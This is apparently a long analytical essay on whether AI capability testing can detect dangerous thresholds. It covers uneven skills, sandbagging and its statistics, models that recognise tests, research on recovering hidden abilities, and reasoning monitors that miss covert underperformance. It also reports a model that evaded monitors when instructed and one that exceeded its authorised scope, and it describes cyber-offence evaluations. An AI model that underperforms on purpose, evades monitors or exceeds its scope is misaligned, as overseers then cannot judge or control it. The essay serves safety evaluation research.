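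The last skill can also arrive abruptly even when progress is gradual. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The improvement from 95% to 99% looks modest when measured on single steps, but it takes the whole task from nearly hopeless to quite feasible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point with an S-shaped curve in which several factors reinforce one another. Harm can rise steeply without any jump in the factors themselves. The paper does not fit the curve to data, so it shows that such a rise is possible but does not estimate when one might happen.

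Mollick gives a harmless example of this. For over a year, AI models had been able to do the intellectually demanding part of making a slide presentation, reading the sources and deciding what to put on each slide. But they had to produce the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a picture, and the presentations suddenly improved. Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Because AI companies concentrate their work on such problems, Mollick expects sudden advances with little warning, and he advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks.

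The severity of this problem depends on how closely the skills improve together. If one underlying improvement raises all of them, they reach human level at about the same time. Testers then get little warning, but they can still judge every part of the task when the system crosses the threshold. If the skills develop separately, testers have time to study the early ones, but those skills may surpass the experts before the system crosses the threshold.

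### A strength in place of a missing skill

Testers tend to divide a harmful task into the steps a person would follow and check whether a system can do each one, but a system may not need to follow those steps. The first chess programs to beat the best players very likely judged positions less well than their opponents, and made up for it by searching far more moves. Go programs that could beat top professionals had a weakness that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. Anyone who had listed the skills needed to beat a champion would probably have included the ones these programs lacked, and wrongly concluded that the programs could not win.

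Language models work around their weaknesses too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a profound weakness. For example, models that cannot store new long-term memories rely on enormous context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once). The paper rightly warns that such contortions make a system look more general than it is, but a good enough workaround could still let the system complete a dangerous task.

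In research, too, a system with poor judgment about which ideas are promising could try all of them and keep the ones that work, if experiments require few resources. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with exceptional engineering ability could speed up AI research even if they remained limited at thinking of new ideas, because engineering is a major bottleneck.

People can also supply the missing skill. Toner thinks that teams of humans and AI systems may stay important for a long time, because humans can cover the areas where AI is weak. She has ordinary work in mind, but someone with bad intentions could cover those areas too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that denying a system direct access to tools does not close every route to harm, since people may act on what it writes. They also object to risk models that multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because a zero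 for any factor makes the total risk zero. That may be correct for a particular route to harm, but it has to be justified for that route.

Expert testers may be able to grade every answer in their tests and still not have tested the route the system would take. Morris and colleagues warn that profiles based on human mental abilities may lead people to overlook important skills that humans do not have.

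### Tests arranged by human difficulty

An examiner can learn less from asking an AI system an easy question than from asking a student one. A student who cannot add fractions will not pass a calculus exam. But Toner cites models from 2024 that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, written to be hard to look up online, yet struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

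Uneven capabilities weaken one of the main ways of ruling a capability out, which is to show that the model fails at easier tasks. Failure on basic laboratory questions is reassuring only if those questions are easier for the model, as they are for a person, than guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. Karnofsky's limit evals have the same problem if developers use them only after a model passes easier tests. A model could fail an easier test for some odd reason and never be given the later one that would have revealed the dangerous ability.

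Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why average scores mislead by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are further apart. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. At a random point on the bridge, the expected length of the span underfoot is

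0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the longer spans still make up 80% of its length. Gans argues that larger models can likewise become more reliable overall while remaining just as uneven in relative terms.

Gans considers whether people should rely on AI at work. Testers looking for a dangerous ability have the opposite problem, because poor average performance can hide a small area in which the model is very reliable. How much an attacker gains from such an area depends on whether they can find it. An attacker who can check each answer, for instance by running a piece of code, can learn where the model is reliable and avoid using it elsewhere. A novice who cannot tell good laboratory advice from bad will keep acting on bad advice.

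The worry about test order has a fairly good answer. Language models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, so failing an easy test is still some evidence of weakness. Developers can also run the hard tests whatever the results on the easy ones, which costs more but does not require experts to judge anything beyond their ability. The objection therefore counts more against a badly arranged testing programme than against the claim that experts can still judge dangerous systems.

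### The weakest-link reply

Defenders of the ordering claim can accept that capabilities are uneven and reply that success at a dangerous task depends on the system's weakest necessary skill. If one failed step ruins the task, a system crosses the threshold when that skill becomes good enough. At that point, the skill is close to the level the task requires. If that level is no higher than that of human experts, they can judge the skill even if the system's other skills far exceed theirs.

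Mollick gives an example of a weakest link. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. They completed about 12 work-years of conventional reviewing in two days, and the system was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data. These failures accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet they prevented full automation.

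Morris and colleagues partly support the same view of catastrophic harm. They write that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single narrow skill, and that improvement in a model's weakest general abilities, with less unevenness among them, may be a sign that it could carry out complex plans. A very uneven system might still need people to make up for its weaknesses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which compares systems with people on ten mental faculties, likewise states that a system below the human median on even one of them is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.

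A critic can ask how testers would know which skill is the weakest. If they cannot grade a system's weapon designs, they cannot tell whether the designs are brilliant or worthless, and if they are worthless, weapon design is itself the weakest skill. The best answer is that testers should have tested this skill earlier, when the designs were about as good as an expert's and experts could confirm it. That result stands unless later models lose the ability. Each skill then has its own lead, and testers can confirm the skills one at a time as they reach expert level. This requires someone to have tested each skill at the right moment, which a large jump between models could prevent.

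The reply also gets some help from the reasons why AI is uneven. Toner lists four:

- Some tasks have results that are easy to verify, so developers can train a model on them with a clear signal of success.
- Some jobs depend on context that is hard to turn into text, such as knowing which colleague can approve an exception.
- Some settings contain adversaries who want the system to fail.
- Some work is physical, or benefits from physical experience.

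The most important difference between tasks here is how easy they are to verify. If models improve fastest where success is easy to check, as they have in mathematics and programming, then testers will often be able to use an answer key to grade the skills furthest beyond human level, and will often need an expert's opinion for those still near or below it. This favours the ordering claim, but only as a tendency. For example, a model might become superb at predicting some measurable property of a molecule while nobody could check whether the molecule would work as a weapon.

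Even if the weakest-link reply is right about the order, it does not guarantee a useful lead. Suppose every skill but one is at 8 times expert level, and the last is at half expert level. If a single new model raises the last skill to 8 times expert level, performance on the whole task jumps from half the required level to 8 times that level.

### How far one skill replaces another

The argument about unexpected routes assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, which the weakest-link reply assumes is impossible. Economists describe the range of possibilities between these assumptions with a standard formula called constant elasticity of substitution, used, for instance, to model how far a factory can replace workers with machines. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same family of averages to score general intelligence.

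For two equally weighted skills, a and b, the formula is

overall ability = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

The power mean raises each skill to the power p, averages the results, and then reverses the power to return to the original scale. p sets how easily one skill can substitute for the other. When p is far below 0, the weaker skill determines almost everything. The stronger skill counts for more as p rises, and at p = 1 the formula gives an ordinary average. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two skills' product.

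For example, a system might have one skill at 8 times expert level and another at 0.5 times, and a task might become dangerous at an overall ability of 1.

| Rule | p | Overall ability | Crosses the threshold? | Weaker skill needed to cross, if the stronger is at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | towards minus infinity | 0.5 | No | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.94 | No | 0.53 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 2 | Yes | 0.125 |
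| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 4.25 | Yes | None |

The same system scores half the threshold under the weakest-link rule and more than four times the threshold under the arithmetic mean. It crosses the threshold when p is above about −0.88, so the harmonic mean (p = −1) puts it just below.

The formula also affects whether experts can judge the skill that determines if a system crosses the threshold. Suppose they can measure the weaker skill accurately but cannot tell whether the stronger one is at 4 or 8. Under the weakest-link rule, this doesn't matter, because the weaker skill must reach 1 in either case. With the harmonic mean, it matters very little, because the weaker skill must reach 0.57 if the stronger is at 4 and 0.53 if it is at 8. With the geometric mean, the requirement falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so experts could misjudge it by a factor of two. With the arithmetic mean, the system is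 over the threshold whatever the weaker skill is, so the result depends entirely on the stronger skill, which experts find harder to judge.

Nobody has measured p for a real dangerous task, and it probably differs from one task to another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues against relying on the arithmetic mean, because the mean lets strengths hide serious gaps. It also considers the weakest-link rule often impractical, because the score changes only when the weakest area improves. Both arguments are about how to score general intelligence, and they don't show how skills combine when someone tries to break into a network or make a pathogen.

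The Cochrane reviews suggest that it also matters who is using the system. Without a person, the system could not fully automate the work because it could not email authors, much as the weakest-link rule would predict. With a person to handle those cases, it could save years of work. So an uneven system should have more trouble reaching thresholds that require it to act alone, such as OpenAI's Critical level in cyber. For uplift thresholds, a person can fill the gaps. At the lower biological levels, specialists can still judge what the system supplies. Anthropic's CB-2 is more worrying, because a well-funded team could do the laboratory work itself and use the system only in place of a rare specialist. The system could then cross the threshold despite poor practical skills, by giving the advice that the fewest people can judge.

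To learn about substitution, testers could have a system attempt a whole task on a safe stand-in, both alone and with human help, and compare the results with its scores on the separate steps. If it never does better on the whole task than on its worst step, the weakest-link rule is a good approximation. If it succeeds despite failing some steps, either the system or the person has found a way around them. Where anyone can check the result of the whole task, a success lets testers confirm the capability without knowing p.

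## The case that detecting the first crossing is not enough

Even if experts can recognize when an AI system first becomes dangerous, that may not be enough, for two reasons. First, when experts conclude that a system lacks a capability, they assume that it tried to succeed, which is an assumption about its motives. Second, there is more than one dangerous level, so after the first crossing a developer still has to show that each stronger system is below the next level.

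If the first argument is right, the verification asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because verifying a system's capabilities would depend partly on verifying its motivations. Verifying motivations is the harder task, which people were supposed to be able to postpone by verifying capabilities.

### What a failed test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of behaviour can establish a lower bound on a system's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything it can do. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory errors in a set of security tasks. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had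 several attempts.

A model might do better with other tools or further training than it did in its developer's tests, yet developers sometimes write as if those tests gave an upper bound. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it assesses capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Testing at full effort is sensible, but it yields the highest score only among the settings OpenAI tried.

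Nobody needs to suppose that GPT-4 Turbo was hiding anything. Sandbagging is a separate reason for failure, and the possibility of it reduces what testers can learn from a failed test. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. A model without the ability always fails their test, and a model that has it and tries will pass 90% of the time. The model fails. If the testers are sure it tried, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to

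0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9%.

If evaluators think a capable model would hold back 30% of the time, then a capable model fails the test with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and a failed test lowers the chance that the model is capable from 50% to only 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%.

| Chance that a capable model holds back | Chance it has the ability after failing a test that catches 90% | After failing a test that catches 99% |
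|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 30% | 27% | 23% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A better test helps a great deal, but only when the testers trust the model to perform as well as it can. In the 30% row, where they lack that trust, cutting the test's own misses by a factor of ten changes the answer by only four percentage points. Those testers would do better to investigate whether the model might underperform on purpose.

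The problem is less serious for misuse by people than for systems acting on their own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse, because they need only consider abilities that an attacker could draw out. Testers can do this if they are better than attackers at drawing out abilities, for instance because only they can fine-tune the model. They lose that advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For a system acting on its own, testers would have to draw out every ability it could use by itself, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to confirm that testers have done so.

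A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test is dangerous, because an attacker can still use the capabilities the test missed. A model that underperforms for everyone is no more useful to an attacker than a weak model.

### An examiner and four shades of grey

*What Lies Beyond Perception* formalizes this argument mathematically in its partition theory. An agent's partition groups the inputs it cannot tell apart. The theory is built around an "echo test", in which an examiner sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that input.

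For example, suppose the inputs are four shades of grey paint, numbered from light to dark. The examiner cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, so it sees only light and dark. Anna can tell all four apart. Ben confuses 2 with 3 but recognises 1 and 4. Carl cannot tell any of them apart.

| Examinee | Replies to shades 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, answering openly | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Four correct replies |
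| Anna, hiding her sharper eyesight | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Four correct replies |
| Ben | 1, 2, 2, 4 | A light reply to a dark shade |
| Anna, holding back | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Light replies to both dark shades |
| Carl | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Light replies to both dark shades |

Ben cannot pass because he has to give the same reply to 2 and 3, and no single reply can look both light and dark. Yet he can tell 1 from 2, which the examiner cannot, so his failure reveals one gap but does not show that he sees less overall. Anna can pass in two ways, so a pass establishes only a minimum level of ability, as it did for the wine taster.

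Anna can also fail on purpose. If she gives exactly Carl's replies, no examiner can tell them apart by the replies alone, however good the examiner's eyesight. An examiner with better eyesight helps only if Anna's imitation is imperfect somewhere the examiner looks. To conclude from a failure that an examinee cannot see a difference, the examiner must assume that the examinee passes whenever it can. The paper calls such an examinee cooperative.

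The proof depends on several assumptions:

- An examinee's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier questions.
- The examiner tries every input. With fewer questions it may never send the pair that Ben confuses.
- An examinee that hides its ability knows how its target would reply. The theorem establishes that suitable replies exist, and leaves open whether a real model could work them out.
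- The examinee stays the same throughout. Fine-tuning a model produces a different examinee, to which the result does not apply.

The theory is also about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without being able to do anything else. Because of these limits, testers may still catch real models that hide an ability badly. But they can't conclude from a failed test that a model lacks the ability unless they have some reason to think it tried.

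One such reason could come from information that the examinee does not control. If the examiner has a reliable record of which paint pots Anna opened and compares it with her replies, she can conceal only what the record omits. A log that an AI system cannot write to might serve this purpose, but asking the system to explain itself in the same stream of text would not.

### Models that recognise tests

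Concealment is possible in theory, but only evidence about actual models can show whether it is likely. Recognising a test would be a first step towards it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 an Anthropic model openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with it, misbehaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic suspected a harmless mechanism, in which recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent. These were tests of conduct, but a model that recognises them may also recognise tests of dangerous ability.

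OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations undetected. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

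This result shows that Astra can sandbag when asked to. It does not show whether Astra would do so unasked, so anyone who relies on a low score from Astra is also assuming that it would not. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations. The card now states that the absence of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider those results together with the findings on awareness of being tested.

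Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to Infobae. Astra's biology results show how hard it is to interpret a disappointing score. Zvi reports that its scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level and rose a little overall on those for the Critical level, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His best guess is that the model sensed it was being evaluated and underperformed, consciously or not. But OpenAI's scores would look much the same if the model had made little progress in biology.

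SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that simpler explanation some support. SecureBio, an outside group, also tested a variant without biological safeguards and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in ability. Removing the safeguards makes it less likely that refusals lowered the scores, but it does not rule out deliberate underperformance. The theory implies that answers alone cannot show whether the model underperformed deliberately, because testers would first need to know how an honest model of the same ability would have answered.

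### Drawing out a hidden ability

The obvious reply is that testers can train the model as well as question it, and the imitation result applies only to a model that nobody alters. *What Lies Beyond Perception* summarises several experiments on recovering hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later found that better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but that only fine-tuning recovered the ability in one of the models on a programming task.

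Tice and colleagues (2025) instead added random noise to models' weights. Models that were not underperforming got worse as the noise increased. Models told to underperform improved at some noise levels, and the improvement was significant in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. The evidence for models that underperform without being told to is thinner, because it comes only from Mistral Large, which underperformed after reading a developer's note that gave it a reason to. In two runs with noise, its accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems recovered from about 67% to 100%.

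These results make a permanently hidden ability less likely. However, researchers had deliberately installed or prompted most of the underperformance, so they knew what there was to find. A tester who sees no improvement after adding noise cannot tell whether the model lacks a hidden ability or the noise damaged one before it could show.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a different objection, that fine-tuning may reveal an ability when people have examples to train on, such as known security flaws, but nobody has examples of attacks that no human has thought of. Fine-tuning would then work for the first thresholds, which are near or below expert level, and less well for later ones. Their objection is a little too broad, because developers can also train a model by rewarding successful results, such as a network intrusion or a faster program, without showing it how to get them. But this training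 has little effect on a model that always fails on purpose, because there are no successes to reinforce. It also requires someone to recognise success, so the grading problem remains in fields that lack ground truth.

Testers can get more evidence by monitoring a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues (2025), also summarised in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asked models to underperform while a second model read their reasoning and answers. Among attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did. It still caught most attempts when the models knew about it, but its error rate was several times higher. Trying to be covert also made most of the models worse at underperforming.

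### The next threshold

Even if testers can rely on a model to show its full ability in tests, and they detect it crossing its first threshold, the developer still has to find out whether the model or its successor has reached the next one.

Once a model has crossed the first threshold, developers can no longer argue that it is safe because it fails the easy tests, as earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate biological tests for the High and Critical levels. Because the model meets the High threshold, any argument that it has not reached Critical must rely on the harder Critical tests, whose tasks are closer to the limits of what experts can design and grade.

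Developers also have to repeat the assessment for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra met it in November, while the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not. The July finding covered only the GPT-5.6 models, so it described OpenAI's frontier for about four months. In cyber, as Zvi points out, OpenAI has published no higher level to test for, so it has not said what further ability would require still stronger safeguards.

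A defender of the ordering claim might treat the first crossing as a warning that the second is approaching. Developers reason similarly when they watch for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. Both abilities may appear between one test and the next, or a single improvement, such as a better way of using an existing model, may produce both at once.

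The 2026 releases give some idea of the spacing. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3 and the GPT-6.2 card on November 17, 75 days later. That is about half the time the UK specialists needed to build Zero Energy.

### Reading the working when every answer is right

Evaluators may be able to keep measuring AI models' capabilities without building harder tests. Two students with full marks on an exam may have reached their answers differently, and a teacher who reads their working could guess which would do better on a harder exam. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies this idea to AI models, whose transcripts record their reasoning and use of tools.

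The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by half-year of release and counted a test question as saturated if the three strongest models of one period all answered it correctly. A language model then judged each model from the next period by comparing its answers in pairs with those of earlier models, seeing only correct answers to saturated questions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well the newer model would do on the harder questions, then checked the prediction.

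Across 16 models, comparing transcripts in pairs cut the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 relative to a baseline that assumed each new model was as able as the average earlier one. A typical error was therefore about 2.3 times smaller. Scoring transcripts one at a time did much worse and was not significantly better than the baseline. So even when a model gets a perfect score, its transcripts can contain more information about its ability, which testers can extract without a human expert.

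The method is less dependable over longer periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of the ten half-year tests. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering. A developer would most want to measure a new kind of model correctly, and underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. The experiment revealed the mistake because harder questions already existed, but a developer whose hardest test is saturated has no harder questions to check against.

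The method may also be vulnerable to sandbagging, since the study did not test models that were trying to look weaker. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the error three to four times larger in programming, cyber and science, so the method relies on the reasoning being a fair record of how the model works. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Even an accurate prediction would only place a model relative to earlier ones, and someone would still have to say where on that scale the next threshold lies.

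Other tests avoid the ceiling by using results from nature. In EUREKA-Bench, which Turner describes, a model has to invent a method for predicting, for instance, the stability of proteins. OpenAI scores the predictions against results the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. Such tests can measure useful scientific skills past expert level, but how much those skills would help someone make a weapon remains a matter of judgment.

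### What developers do after a crossing

Defenders of the ordering claim can accept much of this and still value detecting the first crossing. It gives developers a reason they can show other people for adopting costly safeguards, and time to build them before models reach the next level. Safeguards also protect against abilities that nobody has measured. Even if a model is far more capable than its test scores suggest, it cannot attack outside networks from an isolated computer unless it can break the isolation.

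OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger training runs for longer. When it determined that Astra might reach the Critical level in cyber, it encrypted stored versions of the model, required each model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use, and paused work that did not comply with the new controls. OpenAI could justify each of these steps without testers establishing an upper bound on Astra's ability.

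Barnett and Thiergart point out that safeguards must protect against more than the abilities a system has demonstrated, but these abilities are only a lower bound and do not show how much more protection is needed. They also think that tests after training may come too late for a misaligned system, since training and internal use could lead to a loss of control. They hold that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which people must act, but that waiting until then is risky.

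The time gained by detecting a crossing helps only if developers use it, and the pauses of 2026 were short. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, after meeting new safety and security requirements, and released Astra the following week. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February, and would no longer pause unless it was well ahead of its competitors. Under that policy, a detected crossing would lead to a pause only in favourable commercial conditions, much as Karnofsky's escape clause would allow.

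OpenAI treated the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and released it with safeguards. But Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved Astra's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports the view that after crossing a first threshold, developers have to base their decisions increasingly on verifying models' motivations.

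It also shows that tests of behaviour can change a decision, at least when a model misbehaves during testing. It is harder to use such tests to establish that a model is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. OpenAI released it in November.

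## Cyber offence: thresholds crossed on tests with checkable results

The claim that AI systems cross critical risk thresholds before they exceed expert judgment should be easier to support in cyber offence than in any other domain, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. If experts could not judge a dangerous system here, they probably could not judge one in biology or AI research. Cyber offence is also the only domain in which OpenAI has announced that a model reached Critical, its top risk level.

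Testers could still grade the models' results in 2026, when they confirmed that the models had crossed the cyber-offence threshold. This is what defenders of the claim that AI systems cross critical risk thresholds before they exceed expert judgment would predict. But the models did better than the testers had forecast, and nobody knows how far past the threshold they are.

### How a cyber range works

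A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can stage attacks without harming a real organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building its own ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic and fairly simple, and seldom included the monitoring that a real attacker would face. A range can have many machines with different operating systems, connected as they would be in a company.

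Testers give the model a goal and decide in advance what will count as proof of success. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the model had to supply the hash of an administrator's password, a scrambled version that computers store in place of the password itself. AISI could automatically compare the model's answer with the correct hash, which the model had practically no chance of guessing.

On a range with a planned route, testers can also give partial credit by counting the steps a model completes. Without a planned route, they have no list of steps to count.

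Tests with automatic checks still require some judgment. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes several cyber tests and their weaknesses. In ExploitGym, a model receives a description of a software flaw and has to use that flaw to take control of a program. A secret piece of text proves that the model gained control, but a language model judges whether the attack used the right flaw. In CyberGym, a model has to make a program crash, and the crash counts only if it does not also happen in a repaired version of the program. However, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the test's flaw descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw.

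### The Last Ones and the argument over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It reached the goal in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded six times out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* adds that this version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

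Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model has a capability, but they are too few to measure it precisely. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos succeeded six times and the earlier one three times. If the two were equally able, the newer one would still have had six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The results are weak evidence that the newer version was better, although the three successes in April had already shown that Mythos could carry out the whole attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security, and planned to test models on better-protected networks where people respond to incidents.

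Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several cyber tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two sources of confusion. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger version. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they could not measure how far apart the models were.

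Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, including some newer and harder ones, and estimated that the stronger version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of access to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a widely checked code library, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

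Discovery is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. Testers can confirm each flaw a model finds, but a short list could mean the model is weak or the program has few flaws left. Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. It could equally mean Mythos missed flaws that a later model will find.

Epoch AI concluded that, overall, the abilities of Mythos were more than hype. Its review came out about two months after Anthropic gave partners access to the model. Experts could therefore settle much of the dispute fairly quickly, but only because someone had built new tests after the old ones no longer showed differences between the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated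 in months".

### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level in cyber. In August it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. After further tests, it announced on September 1 that it believed the model had reached Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which treats the gap as a sign that the original test was exhausted. Leaked answers might explain part of the gap, but the newer flaws might also be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

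A low percentage can also understate a model's ability. noze reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. According to Epoch AI, the test's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws it includes allow the kind of attack required. If OpenAI used the full test under the same conditions, and 65% of the flaws allow the attack, Astra succeeded on about two thirds (42.4 / 65) of the flaws it could have exploited.

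The most convincing evidence came from flaws that nobody had reported before, because a model cannot have memorised them. OpenAI says Astra discovered and used two such flaws while taking the new version of ExploitBench. In expert-led assessments, it found more in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. Experts could confirm these results by running the attacks.

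Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns the first of its two conditions for Critical, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Confirming that an attack worked takes little judgment, but OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", and someone has to decide which systems are hardened. So experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

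OpenAI made this decision about its own model. It had some reason to be careful with the label, because a Critical model requires stronger safeguards, and it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to build them.

### Scoring targets that have no answer key

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside assessment by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive security skills, though Irregular carried it out with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges that use current software and hardware anyone can obtain. Irregular gives the model a security objective whose completion it can verify, but does not plant a flaw or plan a route.

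In effect, testers check whether the attack worked instead of comparing the model's method with a prepared answer. For instance, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. Anyone can see whether a message has changed, even if they didn't know the flaw existed.

Failures are harder to interpret on such targets, because there may be no way in. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and that a capable model breaks into a vulnerable target 90% of the time. If the testers planted a flaw, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability to 9%, as in the earlier example of a model that is sure to try. If there is only an even chance that the target has any way in, a capable model fails with probability

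0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55,

and a failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability only to 0.55 / 1.55, or 35%. Repeating the test on the same target hardly helps. Even after an unlimited number of failures, the chance would still be 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%, because the target might be impossible to break into. Testers need many different targets, or another attacker who succeeds where the model failed.

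Astra solved 86 of Irregular's challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

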